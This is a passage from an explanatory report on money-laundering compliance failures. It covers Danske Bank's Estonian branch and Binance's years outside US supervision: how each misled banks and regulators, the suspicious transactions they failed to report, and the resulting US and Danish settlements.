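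The second figure, $160 billion, is what the branch processed through US banks for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2016, very roughly €120 billion at the exchange rates of those years. It too covers payments of every kind. It largely overlaps with the €200 billion, so adding the two would count many payments twice.

From 2007 on, the branch filed SARs with Estonia's financial intelligence unit, the counterpart of FinCEN, on 653 of the roughly 10,000 customers who were in the portfolio at some point. The unit meanwhile sent the branch inquiries about 1,007 of the 10,000. In March 2010 Danske's executive board, which runs the bank from day to day, noticed that the branch was filing 30% of all such reports in Estonia. According to the minutes, the board was told that this was because Danske had higher standards than other Estonian banks. The reports could equally have reflected the number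 of suspicious customers at the branch.

### Why head office saw so little

The branch ran on its own computer system, so Danske's head office in Copenhagen could not monitor transactions there as it did elsewhere in the group. Many of the customer files were in Estonian or Russian. Danske had planned to move its Baltic operations onto the group's system but cancelled the project in 2008 because the executive board concluded it would "simply be too expensive". The board's minutes record that the bank would have to make an extra effort on compliance to compensate.

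That effort did not produce an adequate substitute. The branch had no automated transaction monitoring. Account managers were supposed to check payments by hand, but Danske's auditors concluded in 2014 that the managers had too many customers to do this effectively. The branch generally did not screen incoming payments automatically, and it did not check them against sanctions lists at all.

Head office in Copenhagen therefore had to rely on what the branch told it. Even its internal audits were little help, because branch employees did almost all the auditing. In November 2012 an audit gave the branch's anti-money-laundering work the best of four ratings and made no recommendations. Some branch managers also hid information on purpose. In July 2013 they discussed how to "camouflage" the non-resident business from head office, and one wrote that what mattered was "how we look in this case,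 not how it really is".

Head office also received warnings in languages it could read, so separate computers and foreign-language files do not fully explain why it did so little. In June 2007 the Russian central bank wrote that clients of the Estonian bank were taking part in transactions "of doubtful origin" worth billions of roubles a month, possibly including money laundering. Denmark's financial supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske and asked for comments. That August Danske replied that a recent inspection by the Estonian supervisor had produced no "material observations". But the inspectors had found the written rules mostly adequate and the checks on non-resident customers insufficient. An English summary of their findings reached Copenhagen about three weeks after the reply. Bruun & Hjejle comment that it would have been more correct to tell the Danish supervisor the opposite.

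In October 2012 two members of the executive board approved a memo on foreign-exchange services for non-resident customers. One of them added a handwritten note asking why these customers had opened accounts at the Estonian branch. A year later a senior compliance executive warned that the business was larger than he had believed and that head office would not have accepted some of the customers. He suggested an "independent" review of the branch's controls, but Danske did not carry one out.

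### The whistleblower and the slow closure

On December 27, 2013, a senior employee of the branch emailed head office to allege that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. The first email concerned a UK company that had filed false accounts with the British companies registry. According to the whistleblower, a branch employee had helped the company replace those accounts with others that were also false. Further emails followed until April 2014.

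This time Danske sent auditors from outside the branch. Within days they confirmed that some customers were shell companies with false or missing information in their files. One auditor described a "fire raging". In February 2014 a branch employee told three of the auditors that the files did not name the real owners of some money because doing so could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. The auditors recommended an independent review of all non-resident customers. An outside auditing firm then found 17 critical or significant weaknesses, and said the critical ones were worse than those it had seen at other banks in the region.

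By February 2014, then, head office knew that the branch's controls did not work and that some customers' transactions were highly suspicious. Thomas Borgen, Danske's chief executive, responded to the auditors' first findings by recommending an immediate stop to new business and a controlled wind-down of the rest. But the bank did not carry this through:

- **The outside investigation.** Danske hired an investigations firm to look into alleged wrongdoing at the branch, then cancelled the contract in 2014 after two executives objected. One of their concerns was that it would cause more "drama".
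- **The allegations.** The compliance department worked from a list that left out the claim that staff were colluding with customers. It marked five allegations as true, two as still under examination and seven as unverified or only partly verified. That October the internal auditors nevertheless told the executive board and the audit committee that the allegations "have all been investigated".
- **The customer review.** The branch's account managers wrote the assessments of their own customers, for a committee that included branch managers. By January 2015 the branch had ended its relationships with 853 customers, 23% of the portfolio, and it planned to keep most of the rest.
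- **The authorities.** A Danske lawyer in London thought that the bank should tell British law enforcement. The head of compliance told colleagues that the lawyer had said the reverse, and executives later cited this supposed advice as grounds for not reporting to any authority.

Danske's board of directors heard that there were problems, but also that management was dealing with them. It did not see the whistleblower's emails, the outside firm's report or the Estonian supervisor's 2014 inspection report, which a compliance employee called close to the worst they had ever read. When the draft of the inspection report arrived, someone told the executive board that there was "no cause for panic".

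Profit probably contributed to the delay, although the sources differ on how much. At a board meeting in June 2014, Borgen argued against leaving the Baltic countries quickly, because that could lower the sale price of the business. Bruun & Hjejle read this as referring to Danske's Baltic business in general. One executive later recalled Borgen urging caution because there was "a lot of money" in the non-resident portfolio.

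The branch began to close the portfolio in earnest only in the second half of 2015, after a US bank stopped taking its payments and the Estonian supervisor ordered changes. The last accounts closed in early 2016. By the Department of Justice's figures, about $40 billion of the $160 billion went through US banks after the whistleblower came forward.

Journalists made the affair public. In March 2017 a group that included the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used leaked bank records to report on a scheme for moving money out of Russia. In September the group reported on another scheme, in which four UK shell companies with accounts at the branch had allegedly laundered $2.9 billion from Azerbaijan. Danske then commissioned the full investigation and published the results on September 19, 2018. The bank has since said on its web page about the case that it "reacted too late and too slowly".

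### How Danske deceived the US banks

A foreign bank usually needs an account at a US bank, called its correspondent bank, to send dollars for its customers. The correspondent can see the payments but does not know the people behind them, so it asks the foreign bank who they are and how it checks them. The Estonian branch had accounts at three US banks, which the Department of Justice calls US Bank 1, 2 and 3.

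When staff from US Bank 1 visited the branch in September 2008, employees there admitted that they had no automated monitoring. They also said that when US Bank 1 asked about a customer, they would advise the customer to split its business between two or three companies to avoid US Bank 1's monitoring. US Bank 1 objected. In November, executives from Copenhagen told US Bank 1 that it had misunderstood and that the branch would have automated software by the end of 2009, although Danske had already cancelled the project that would have provided it.

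The branch continued to hide customers behind new companies. In late 2011 US Bank 1 asked about a shell company that appeared to be dealing with entities under US sanctions. The account manager replied that there was nothing to add about the company or its affiliates, although the company's owner had three other accounts at the branch. US Bank 1 then refused to take the company's payments. The manager assured the bank that the company was no longer a customer, but the owner kept banking through the other three accounts.

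In April 2013 the branch falsely told US Bank 1 that it had automated monitoring. US Bank 1 still had doubts about the customers, and that summer it decided to end the relationship. It let Danske close the account because it wanted to keep its other business with the Danske group. One Danske executive had written that closing it themselves would be better than the "ignominy" of having US Bank 1 do it.

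Danske now needed what its executives called a "plan b". It approached US Bank 3, where it was already a customer, and said it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers. It did not mention US Bank 1's concerns. US Bank 3 asked for confirmation that the branch's controls met the standards that applied in Denmark. A Danske employee warned colleagues that the bank could not honestly confirm this, but the head of compliance declared in an internal email that the standards were the same. The same email listed gaps, such as the lack of sanctions checks on incoming payments. He justified overlooking them partly by arguing that US Bank 3's own screening would reject payments the branch had failed to block.

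In 2013 the branch stated on forms for US Bank 3 that it had no high-risk customers, no physical presence in Russia and a partly automated monitoring system. All three claims were false. US Bank 3 opened the account that October. In July 2014 it cancelled a planned visit to the branch after a Danske compliance executive reassured it about the group's controls. That December, US Bank 3 asked about recent audits and inspections. An employee in Estonia drafted a candid answer, but the same executive shortened it and left out the Estonian supervisor's critical report, which he had just received.

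| Correspondent | What it did | Non-resident payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Bank 1 | Raised concerns from 2008; agreed on August 1, 2013 that the account would close within 90 days | $34 billion in 2011–2013 |
| US Bank 2 | Told Danske in July 2015 that it was uncomfortable with some payments, and then stopped taking them | No separate figure |
| US Bank 3 | Opened an account in October 2013; asked Danske in May 2015 to stop sending payments for shell companies | $3.8 billion up to January 2016 |

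Danske did not act on US Bank 3's request about shell companies. When US Bank 2 withdrew, Danske moved the payments US Bank 2 had been handling to US Bank 3. It rerouted more than $200 million in non-resident payments this way before the portfolio closed.

### Why the charge was fraud

The US Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Danske Bank A/S*, contains a single count of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Danske knew that the US banks would not open or keep the accounts without information about its customers and controls, and it gave them false information. Prosecutors therefore did not need to prove that any particular payment was laundered money.

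A BSA charge for failing to file SARs would have been a poor fit, because the branch was in Estonia and Estonian law required it to report to Estonia's financial intelligence unit. The US banks were responsible for spotting suspicious payments and reporting them to FinCEN, and Danske's lies misled them about who was making the payments.

US Bank 1 was lied to, but it also had reason for suspicion. Its concerns about the payments led to a large number of SARs, yet it kept processing the payments. An executive there later said he would have moved to "pull the plug" had he known the branch had no automated monitoring. But the branch's employees had told US Bank 1 this in 2008, before Copenhagen contradicted them.

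US Bank 2 learned more by checking the customers themselves. In 2015 Danske gave it a list of 30 customers who made large dollar payments. Bruun & Hjejle report that US Bank 2 checked ten of them. It was uncomfortable with four, five others did business with customers it was uncomfortable with, and it considered the remaining one acceptable. US Bank 2 had been clearing most of the branch's dollar payments, so it could probably have done a similar check years earlier.

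### How one assurance became evidence for the next

Danske's supervisors also relied on its assurances. In February 2012 the Estonian supervisor wrote to its Danish counterpart about serious problems at the branch, and the Danish supervisor asked Danske's head office in Copenhagen for an explanation. In a memo, the branch called its non-resident business "prudent and well organized". The head of compliance in Copenhagen repeated many of the memo's claims, without checking them, in a letter to the Danish supervisor.

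In October of that year, the Danish supervisor wrote to the US Federal Reserve in support of Danske's application to open a branch in New York. It said that its inspection had found no suspicious transactions that Danske had failed to handle properly, and that Danske's plan for fixing its weaknesses appeared sufficient. The inspection covered Danske's activities in Denmark, and the supervisor relied on papers the bank had supplied. When the Estonian complaints resumed in April 2013, Danske's head of compliance told colleagues that the Danish supervisor was "now very worried" because it had vouched for the bank to the US authorities. Danske withdrew the application that August for reasons unrelated to money laundering.

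On April 25, 2013, while the Danish supervisor was still asking questions, branch managers met the chairman of the Estonian supervisor and wrote the minutes themselves, including a sentence in which the supervisor accepted that the branch's internal rules met the requirements. The Estonian supervisor reviewed the minutes and added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average for Estonia. Danske sent the minutes to the Danish supervisor as reassurance. Its compliance department then told the board of directors that the Estonian supervisor had confirmed that the branch's procedures were "appropriate". This presented the branch's claim as the supervisor's finding and left out the supervisor's comment about risk.

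At each stage someone could have checked a sample of customer files. When the auditors did this in 2014, they found serious problems within a few days. Until then, the Estonian supervisor was the main outside body that checked files, and Danske repeatedly played down the supervisor's findings.

### Two supervisors for one branch

Estonia and Denmark shared responsibility for supervising the branch. The Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, checked whether the branch complied with Estonia's money-laundering law. The Danish supervisor oversaw Danske as a whole, including how its board managed risks abroad. Finantsinspektsioon was therefore better placed to examine the customers, but had less influence than the Danish supervisor over the people who could close the business.

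According to *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, published by Eesti Pank, the Estonian central bank, Finantsinspektsioon did tell the Danish authorities of its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. The Danish FSA, Denmark's supervisor, has published an account of how it handled the Russian central bank's letter in 2007. It asked Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who both said there were no problems, and it passed their answer on to the Estonians. It was also reassured that the Estonians had just inspected the bank, although that inspection had found deficiencies.

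The chairman of Finantsinspektsioon said in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) that Danske's investigation had confirmed the results of the regulator's supervision from 2007 to 2015. Its inspectors did identify the central problem in 2007, but their follow-up report in 2009 was milder, and they did not begin the inspection that led to the closure of the non-resident portfolio until 2014. Finantsinspektsioon ordered changes at the branch in July 2015. In March 2016, after the portfolio had closed, the Danish supervisor reprimanded Danske's board for failing to identify and limit the branch's risks.

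In February 2019 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that coordinates national supervisors, opened a formal inquiry into whether the Danish and Estonian authorities had broken EU law. National supervisors hold the votes on the agency's main decision-making board. That April the board rejected a proposed finding against the two authorities, and the agency closed the inquiry without officially determining which of them should have acted.

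### What Danske paid

Danske agreed to forfeit $2,059,979,050 to the United States. The US authorities gave the bank credit for other payments, so the sums in the separate announcements add up to far more than it paid.

| Payment | Amount announced | Amount after credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Justice, forfeiture | $2,060.0 million | about $1,209 million |
| Denmark, fine and confiscation | $672.3 million | $672.3 million |
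| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), penalty | $178.6 million | $178.6 million |
| SEC, repayment of profits with interest | $234.4 million | nothing further |
| Total | $3,145.3 million | about $2,060 million |

The Department of Justice credited about $850 million, which matches the Danish payment and the SEC penalty combined. The exact forfeiture and the Danish total come from the law firm Willkie (2022). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2022), divides the SEC's $234.4 million into $178.6 million of profits and $55.8 million of interest. The SEC treated the $234.4 million as already paid through the criminal cases (Skadden, *Key Takeaways From Danske Bank's Settlement of DOJ and SEC Fraud Charges*, 2022).

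The three settlements also punished different conduct. The SEC alleged that Danske had misled its investors about what it knew. The Danish case concerned breaches of Denmark's money-laundering and banking laws between late 2013 and early 2016. A US investigation into possible sanctions violations at the branch had ended in December 2020 without action, according to Willkie's *OFAC takes no action against Danske Bank* (2020).

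Prosecutors gave Danske full credit for cooperating with their investigation, including by translating evidence and making foreign witnesses available. But they took into account that the bank had not come forward voluntarily and promptly, according to the US Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The department later announced that the United States had transferred $50 million of the forfeited money to Estonia in recognition of Estonia's help.

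### Probation, and the people involved

Bloomberg Law's *Danske Bank Forfeits $2 Billion After Pleading Guilty to Fraud* (2023) reported that a judge approved the plea and sentenced Danske on January 5, 2023. Danske also received three years of probation. Unlike TD Bank, it did not have to accept a monitor chosen for the US case. According to ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, the bank said this was because the Danish supervisor had already required it to have an independent expert.

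During the probation Danske tested its own compliance programme and sent prosecutors annual reports on the results. Prosecutors could speak to the independent expert without the bank present. The plea agreement keeps the reports confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or prosecutors decide to disclose them, so the public cannot easily judge how well the new controls work. The probation ended in December 2025. According to Danske Bank (2025), all formal processes with regulators over the former portfolio were then complete.

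The consequences for individuals are less clear. By September 2018 the investigators had classed 42 employees and agents of the branch as suspicious, and Danske had reported eight former employees to the Estonian police. Bruun & Hjejle could not establish how far any of them had colluded with customers. The firm found that a number of employees in Estonia and Copenhagen had breached their duties to the bank, but it published assessments only of the board, its chairman and Borgen, at their request, and concluded that none of the three had breached their legal obligations.

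Borgen resigned the day the report came out, saying that as chief executive he was responsible for what happened in the bank, according to WealthBriefing's *Danske Bank's CEO resigns as bank publishes report on Estonian portfolio*. Danish prosecutors brought preliminary charges against him in 2019 and dropped them in 2021.

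## Binance to 2023: no reports filed and records altered

TD Bank and Danske Bank had supervisors who could inspect them and order changes. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, avoided US supervision by never registering with FinCEN. It had more than a million US customers and never filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. On November 21, 2023, the company and its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in Seattle to federal crimes.

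### What Binance admitted

In its plea agreement, Binance agreed that the Department of Justice's statement of facts was true. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, summarises the main admissions. Binance let people trade with no identifying information except an email address. It did not systematically monitor transactions, and it filed no SARs. It announced that it would block US customers, then helped the most valuable ones to stay. It knew that its system would match US customers with customers in Iran, in breach of US sanctions, and did not prevent this.

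FinCEN's consent order with Binance is more detailed than the company's plea and covers a longer period, from July 2017 to July 2023. The plea covers August 2017 to October 2022. Binance admitted only the facts in the order that were also in its plea, as TD Bank did in its own order. The same limit applies to Binance's settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets (*Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2023). But Binance agreed not to dispute either agency's findings in later cases that agency brings.

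### Why US law applied

A foreign company counts as a money services business under the BSA if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. Binance opened on July 14, 2017. According to FinCEN, it had to file SARs from that day, have an anti-money-laundering programme by October 12, and register by January 10, 2018. Binance wrote its first programme in July 2018. FinCEN said its first chief compliance officer, hired that April, knew little about anti-money-laundering compliance.

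The U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), the prosecutors' brief on Zhao's punishment, says that Binance had more than 2.5 million US customers in September 2020, more than it had in any other country. Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from its US customers between August 2017 and October 2022. It also had more than 100 employees in the United States, some of them senior executives.

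Binance had about 11,000 "VIP" customers, mostly heavy traders, who produced 70% of its trading revenue. About a third of them were US persons. VIP trading also made the exchange more useful to other customers by making it easier to find a buyer or seller. In October 2020, a single US customer accounted for 12% of all trading on Binance.

Registering would have required Binance to check customers' identities, and some customers would have left. Zhao told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and wrote that Binance would not have grown so large if it had followed US law.

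### Accounts opened with an email address

Until August 2021 anyone could open a "Tier One" account at Binance with just an email address. Binance carried out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, only if the customer wanted to withdraw two bitcoin or more in a day. Two bitcoin were at times worth over $130,000. Customers who already had such accounts could keep trading until May 2022. The CFTC found that by February 2022 Binance had verified only 30% to 40% of its customers.

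The withdrawal limit applied to each account, and Binance did not know who owned the accounts. Someone could withdraw 20 bitcoin in a day by opening eleven accounts under different email addresses and taking slightly less than two from each. Banks must add up each person's cash transactions, but Binance had no reliable way to do this for withdrawals.

One of the services that took advantage was BestMixer, a "mixer" that took in cryptocurrency and sent it on in a way that hid where it came from. FinCEN found that BestMixer used several Binance accounts to send more than $40 million in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin, just under the limit. These transfers were only part of its business at Binance, which admitted to processing more than $275 million in deposits from BestMixer and more than $273 million in withdrawals between February 2018 and May 2019, when the Dutch authorities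 shut the mixer down.

Thieves who robbed the exchange Zaif in September 2018 also laundered 1,451.7 bitcoin, then worth more than $9.5 million, through Binance. They moved it in amounts of 1.99 to 2 bitcoin, which would have taken at least 726 transactions. A senior manager recommended against closing the accounts, describing the activity as "a type of standard money laundering".

Withdrawals that stay just below a limit are recognisable, because few honest customers have any reason to withdraw 1.99 bitcoin repeatedly. In August 2018 a Binance service provider told the chief compliance officer that it was tracking more than $130 million stolen by hackers, some of whom were cashing out at Binance and appeared to be keeping their withdrawals just under two bitcoin. In March 2019 a service provider warned that nobody could check customers against sanctions lists without knowing their names.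 Binance kept opening accounts without knowing customers' names for more than two years after that. Its early training did not teach staff to recognise when one person had opened several accounts or was avoiding the limit.

### Brokers and their unnamed clients

Binance also let firms it called "exchange brokers" bring in clients, who traded through sub-accounts under the broker's account and did not have to register with Binance. Exchange brokers could open any number of sub-accounts, while other business customers were limited to 1,000 each. Binance told business customers that there was "no requirement for extensive verification" of the people using sub-accounts.

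Until the end of 2021, Binance did not ask these brokers to confirm that they checked their clients, and it started evaluating those checks only in 2022. Danske's Estonian branch had a similar problem with payment firms whose clients it could not identify, but Binance's broker arrangement was an official product that staff promoted.

Some customers ran their own exchanges through accounts at Binance. Suex, a Russian exchange that handled ransomware payments, had accounts there for years before the US Treasury sanctioned it in September 2021. Garantex began using Binance in March 2019 and continued until a month before the Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. An analytics tool that Binance used showed nearly 100,000 transfers between the two exchanges from 2019 to 2022. FinCEN identified over $100 million in potentially suspicious transactions between Garantex and criminals, none of which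 Binance had reported.

In November 2022 Binance had about 100 exchange brokers. FinCEN reviewed roughly half of them using public information and found that six were US firms, 16 showed clear signs of serving US customers, and 22 appeared to place no restrictions on US customers. Binance could easily have done the same review.

The brokers also let US customers avoid stricter checks elsewhere on the exchange. FinCEN describes a trading firm with close US ties that had changed its registration at Binance three times to avoid regulation. When Binance improved its identity checks, the firm became a client of a broker, which said the firm would no longer need to go through those checks.

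### Helping US customers look foreign

In June 2019 Binance announced that it would stop serving US customers on its main exchange, but on recorded calls that month Zhao and other executives planned how to keep the most valuable ones there. In September Binance opened a separate exchange for US customers, Binance.US, which registered with FinCEN in December.

The method depended on what Binance already knew about the customer. If it had documents showing that the customer was American, staff would privately ask for new ones in the name of an offshore company. If only an IP address showed this, staff would encourage the customer to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Binance began with 22 of its most active US customers. A senior manager told Zhao that staff would handle them individually and offline, so there would be "no work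 order record". Some employees contacted customers under false names because they feared the scheme would leak.

The CFTC found that by October 2020 Binance had made these methods a written policy called "VIP Handling". Staff transferred the customer's fee level, bonuses and withdrawal limits to the new account, so the customer could keep trading much as before under a different name.

Binance's chief compliance officer helped run the scheme. In February 2020 he wrote that Binance could not be seen to have US users but should get them "through other creative means". When a customer could not re-register because its owner had a US passport, he asked whether someone else could submit the application with a foreign passport. In 2021 a broker's lawyer complained that the form would not accept the United States as the country of an executive's passport. A Binance employee advised choosing another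 country, such as the Cayman Islands, and uploading the passport anyway. Anyone relying on the country field would have thought the executive was foreign, even though the passport in the same file was American.

Binance kept one US customer, which FinCEN calls "Customer A", for years. The customer was part of a well-known US trading firm. When it opened its account in January 2018, it gave its country as "USA" and attached an employee's US passport. In September 2020 Binance asked for documents showing the address of the customer's Cayman subsidiary. The next month the chief compliance officer checked that the business team still wanted the customer, then approved an exemption from the rules on US ties. In late 2021 Binance moved the customer's privileges to a new company in the British Virgin Islands. It dropped the customer only as part of its settlement with FinCEN.

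Binance had no location controls for its first two years. In 2019 it added a pop-up asking visitors with US IP addresses to certify that they were not US persons. Visitors could get past it with one click. Zhao received monthly reports showing that 19.9% of customers were in the United States in January 2020 and 17.8% in June, a year after the announced ban.

### "UNKWN": the altered record

Binance claimed to have no US customers, but its finance department's reports broke down users by country. In the September 2020 report, the United States had the largest share of users, about 16% according to CoinDesk (2023). In October's report, the United States was missing, and about 17% of users appeared under a new label, "UNKWN".

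According to FinCEN's order, a senior manager told the employee in charge of the internal database to change these users' country code from "U.S." to "UNKWN" and to restrict who could see information about them. The CFTC found that Zhao had directed staff to make the change. The findings are compatible, since the manager may have been passing on Zhao's instruction. CoinDesk also reported the relabelling in its account of the court papers.

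The new label was false, because Binance knew where these customers were. It could still identify them well enough to estimate that US business customers traded more than $35 billion in cryptocurrency in a single month in late 2021. The change mainly hid the customers from other employees and from anyone who might later obtain the reports.

An auditor who saw only the October report might have concluded that Binance had poor data on a sixth of its users. Comparing it with the September report would have shown that the largest country had disappeared and an "unknown" group of about the same size had replaced it. Someone checking a firm's records therefore needs the earlier versions as well as the current one, and ideally a log of who changed them. The name missing from TD Bank's cash reports was a field that branch staff had failed to fill in, whereas the field at Binance was correct until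 a manager had it changed.

Binance also tried to avoid creating records. Around the same time, Zhao told an employee not to post US data in a group chat and to delete a message that contained some. In October 2020 a member of the VIP team told him that a US trading firm was connecting through Tokyo. Zhao replied that staff should warn the firm not to connect from a US address, and added, "Don't leave anything in writing". The CFTC found that staff, on his instructions, discussed US customers in apps set to delete messages automatically. Investigators still obtained many chats and several recorded calls, but nobody can tell how much evidence is gone.

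### What Binance told regulators and partners

In May 2018 Binance told a US authority that it had no business operations in the authority's jurisdiction. In August 2019 it answered questions about location blocking for a state regulator that supervised one of its partner companies. Binance said that it detected users' IP addresses and "blocks those it determines are based in the U.S." It actually relied on users to certify that they were not US persons. Binance also said that staff manually checked for US persons among customers who used VPNs. FinCEN found that no such check existed and that most users did not have to go through KYC.

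Unlike TD Bank's answer about Zelle monitoring, which was literally true but uninformative, Binance's answers were wrong on points that an outsider could test. In April 2020, another company that was considering a partnership tested Binance's controls. Its compliance team opened an account from an Iranian IP address, giving an address in Iran. The company then told Binance that it was concerned.

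Binance's matching engine automatically paired buyers with sellers, so it was bound to pair some Americans with Iranians if both were on the exchange. Between January 2018 and May 2022 it did so at least 1.1 million times, in trades worth $898.6 million. Binance admitted that it had known this would happen.

Binance.US, the registered exchange, may have served partly to draw regulators' attention away from the main exchange. In 2018 senior managers received two presentations, known as "Tai Chi", one of which proposed a US company that would attract regulators and "insulate Binance". Managers wrote to the presentations' author rejecting the idea, but FinCEN concluded that Binance's later actions were consistent with it. After Binance.US launched, the chief compliance officer remarked that regulators who wanted to punish the main exchange for its past could now go after Binance.US. The chief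 financial officer replied that this had been one of the reasons for having it.

For much of the period, staff at Binance.US had to ask employees of the main exchange in China for key data about Binance.US, even to answer US regulators. A registered firm can fail to produce its records simply because someone else controls them.

### The 31-account test

Binance did not arrange the independent testing that the BSA requires until March 2020, nearly three years after it opened. The reviewers examined 31 accounts, 25 belonging to individuals and six to companies. Binance had rated only one of the companies as high-risk.

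The sample was small, but its main flaw was that the reviewers drew it only from customers who had completed KYC and who moved between ordinary money and cryptocurrency. This excluded all trading of one cryptocurrency for another and everyone with an email-only account, the type of account that BestMixer and the Zaif thieves had used. Even a sample of thousands from the same pool could not have included the customers who worried FinCEN most.

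The reviewers also tested no transactions, so they could see whether a file contained a customer's documents, but not whether the customer had done anything suspicious or whether Binance should have filed a SAR. They did not assess the location controls either, although Binance had identified exposure to high-risk countries as a danger in its own risk assessment that year. Binance's most basic failure was that it had filed no SARs, which the reviewers would have discovered by checking a few transactions against its filings.

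Binance's practices differed from its written rules. The rules prohibited relationships with unlicensed casinos, for example, but FinCEN found more than $1 billion in direct transfers between Binance and known gambling services. A reviewer who read only the rules would have missed these transfers too.

### More than 100,000 suspicious transactions and no SARs

FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance should have reported. They included payments linked to at least 24 types of ransomware, to Hamas, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and to websites selling child sexual abuse material. According to FinCEN, Binance's chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to report suspicious transactions.

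Hydra, a Russian online drug market, was one of the largest sources. FinCEN counted more than 15,000 direct transactions between Hydra and Binance users, worth over $250 million. Binance admitted that about $106 million in bitcoin came from Hydra. FinCEN's figure may be higher because it also includes money sent to Hydra. In July 2020, Binance staff discussed a valuable customer whose account had received Hydra money. They proposed telling the customer to be more careful and to return with a new account, because the current one was "tainted".

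Binance's failure to report therefore differed from TD Bank's, which came mainly from unexamined transactions and too few staff. Binance's monitoring was also poor, but in many of the cases FinCEN describes, its staff or service providers had already identified the suspicious money, and Binance still did not file a SAR. Better monitoring alone would have produced more internal warnings without leading Binance to file SARs.

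FinCEN could count these transactions without Binance's help because bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger. Analysts can match addresses linked to criminals with addresses belonging to an exchange. In January 2020 the analytics firm Chainalysis reported that Binance had received $770 million from illicit sources in 2019, or 27.5% of all the illicit money that reached exchanges. Zhao called this "bad business etiquette", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. But only Binance could supply the names of the people behind the addresses and the records of trades between two customers inside the exchange, because the ledger shows neither.

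FinCEN says it opened its investigation proactively, not in response to an examination, a tip from law enforcement or a disclosure by Binance. There is no public ledger of TD Bank's ACH transfers or of most other private records, so detection by outsiders would usually be harder.

### Answering police requests

Binance often helped the police when they approached it. FinCEN says the company routinely worked with law enforcement on ransomware once notified, and helped Israeli authorities seize funds connected with Hamas. But its help was selective, and it had no formal policy for handling requests until 2020.

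For years Binance also tried to make US agents sign an indemnity, a promise to protect the company from legal action and financial losses, before it would comply with a subpoena. This was its written policy until at least August 2021. In one ransomware case, Binance acted to protect the victim but demanded an indemnity before giving law enforcement any information.

Binance gave important customers better treatment. In 2019 it designed a procedure for telling VIPs about law enforcement inquiries. Employees were not to tell a customer directly to withdraw money and run, but could give a "strong hint", for example by saying that an agency had investigated the account. In July 2020, when a service provider flagged accounts associated with the Islamic State and Hamas, the chief compliance officer told staff to check whether the customer was a VIP and, if so, to close the account, let the customer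 take the money, and explain that outside compliance tools had flagged it.

Answering every police request promptly is no substitute for filing SARs. To make a request, the police must already suspect someone and know which firm to ask, but they can learn from a SAR about a person they have never heard of. Binance's cooperation therefore helped with cases that were already open, but other cases never started because it filed no SARs.

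Binance was also slow to cooperate with the investigations into its conduct. FinCEN said that the company provided late and incomplete documents and refused to fully answer basic questions about US customers, although its cooperation later improved. The Justice Department gave Binance only partial credit for cooperation because it had delayed handing over evidence, including the recorded meetings.

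### The $4.3 billion settlement

Binance pleaded guilty to three offences: conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate the BSA, running that business, and violating sanctions on Iran. The *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023) divides the money as follows.

| Part of the criminal settlement | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Fine | $1,805.5 million |
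| Forfeiture, fees from transactions involving US users | $1,612.0 million |
| Forfeiture, trades between US users and people living in Iran | $898.6 million |
| Total | $4,316.1 million |

The fine was 20% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range, which implies the range started at about $2.26 billion. The Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion, roughly the amount of the fine, towards what Binance owed to FinCEN, the CFTC and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions agency.

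FinCEN set its own penalty at $3.4 billion. It credited $2.47 billion for payments to the Justice Department and the CFTC and suspended another $150 million, leaving $780 million to pay. Binance must pay the suspended amount if FinCEN decides that the company has broken its promises under the order. Those promises include leaving the United States completely, with annual checks for remaining US users among the 35 customers who bring in the most revenue and any others FinCEN identifies.

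The settlement required Binance to pay for two independent monitors, one for three years under the plea agreement and one for five years reporting to FinCEN. FinCEN chooses its monitor from at least three candidates proposed by Binance and can reject them all. It can also extend the monitor's term by up to a year or end it early. The rules on the monitor's access, reporting misconduct by senior managers, and confidentiality are much like those for the Justice Department's monitor at TD Bank.

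An outside consultant also had to review the programme, including whether Zhao's former office or the VIP team could still overrule compliance staff on which customers to drop.

The lookback covers transactions from January 1, 2018 to December 31, 2022. The monitor proposes a consultant, and Binance hires them. The consultant's report was due by May 2025, and Binance then had 90 days to file the missing SARs, with one automatic 60-day extension. Binance must file whenever the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommends it, so its managers, who once had a policy of never reporting, cannot veto a filing. The lookback leaves out Binance's first months and the first seven months of 2023, although FinCEN found violations in both periods.

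The settlement did not make Binance a permanent source of SARs for the United States. FinCEN's monitor does not have to assess reports on transactions after the date of the order. This exclusion is consistent with Binance leaving the US market, but it means the monitor's work will not show whether Binance would report faithfully to FinCEN in the future.

### Changpeng Zhao's plea and sentence

Zhao pleaded guilty to one offence, failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He resigned as chief executive and agreed to a $50 million fine, which the Justice Department would credit against what he paid the CFTC. Binance had to keep him out of its management until three years after a monitor was appointed.

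Prosecutors asked for Zhao to serve 36 months in prison. They calculated a guideline range of 12 to 18 months, while the probation office calculated 10 to 16, because the two disagreed about whether Zhao had known or believed that some of the money was criminal. Prosecutors argued that the guidelines were unsuited to a company of Binance's size, because they add nothing for BSA violations above $100,000 and so recommend the same sentence for $1 trillion as for $100,000. In April 2024 the judge sentenced Zhao to four months.

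## Binance under outside monitors since 2024

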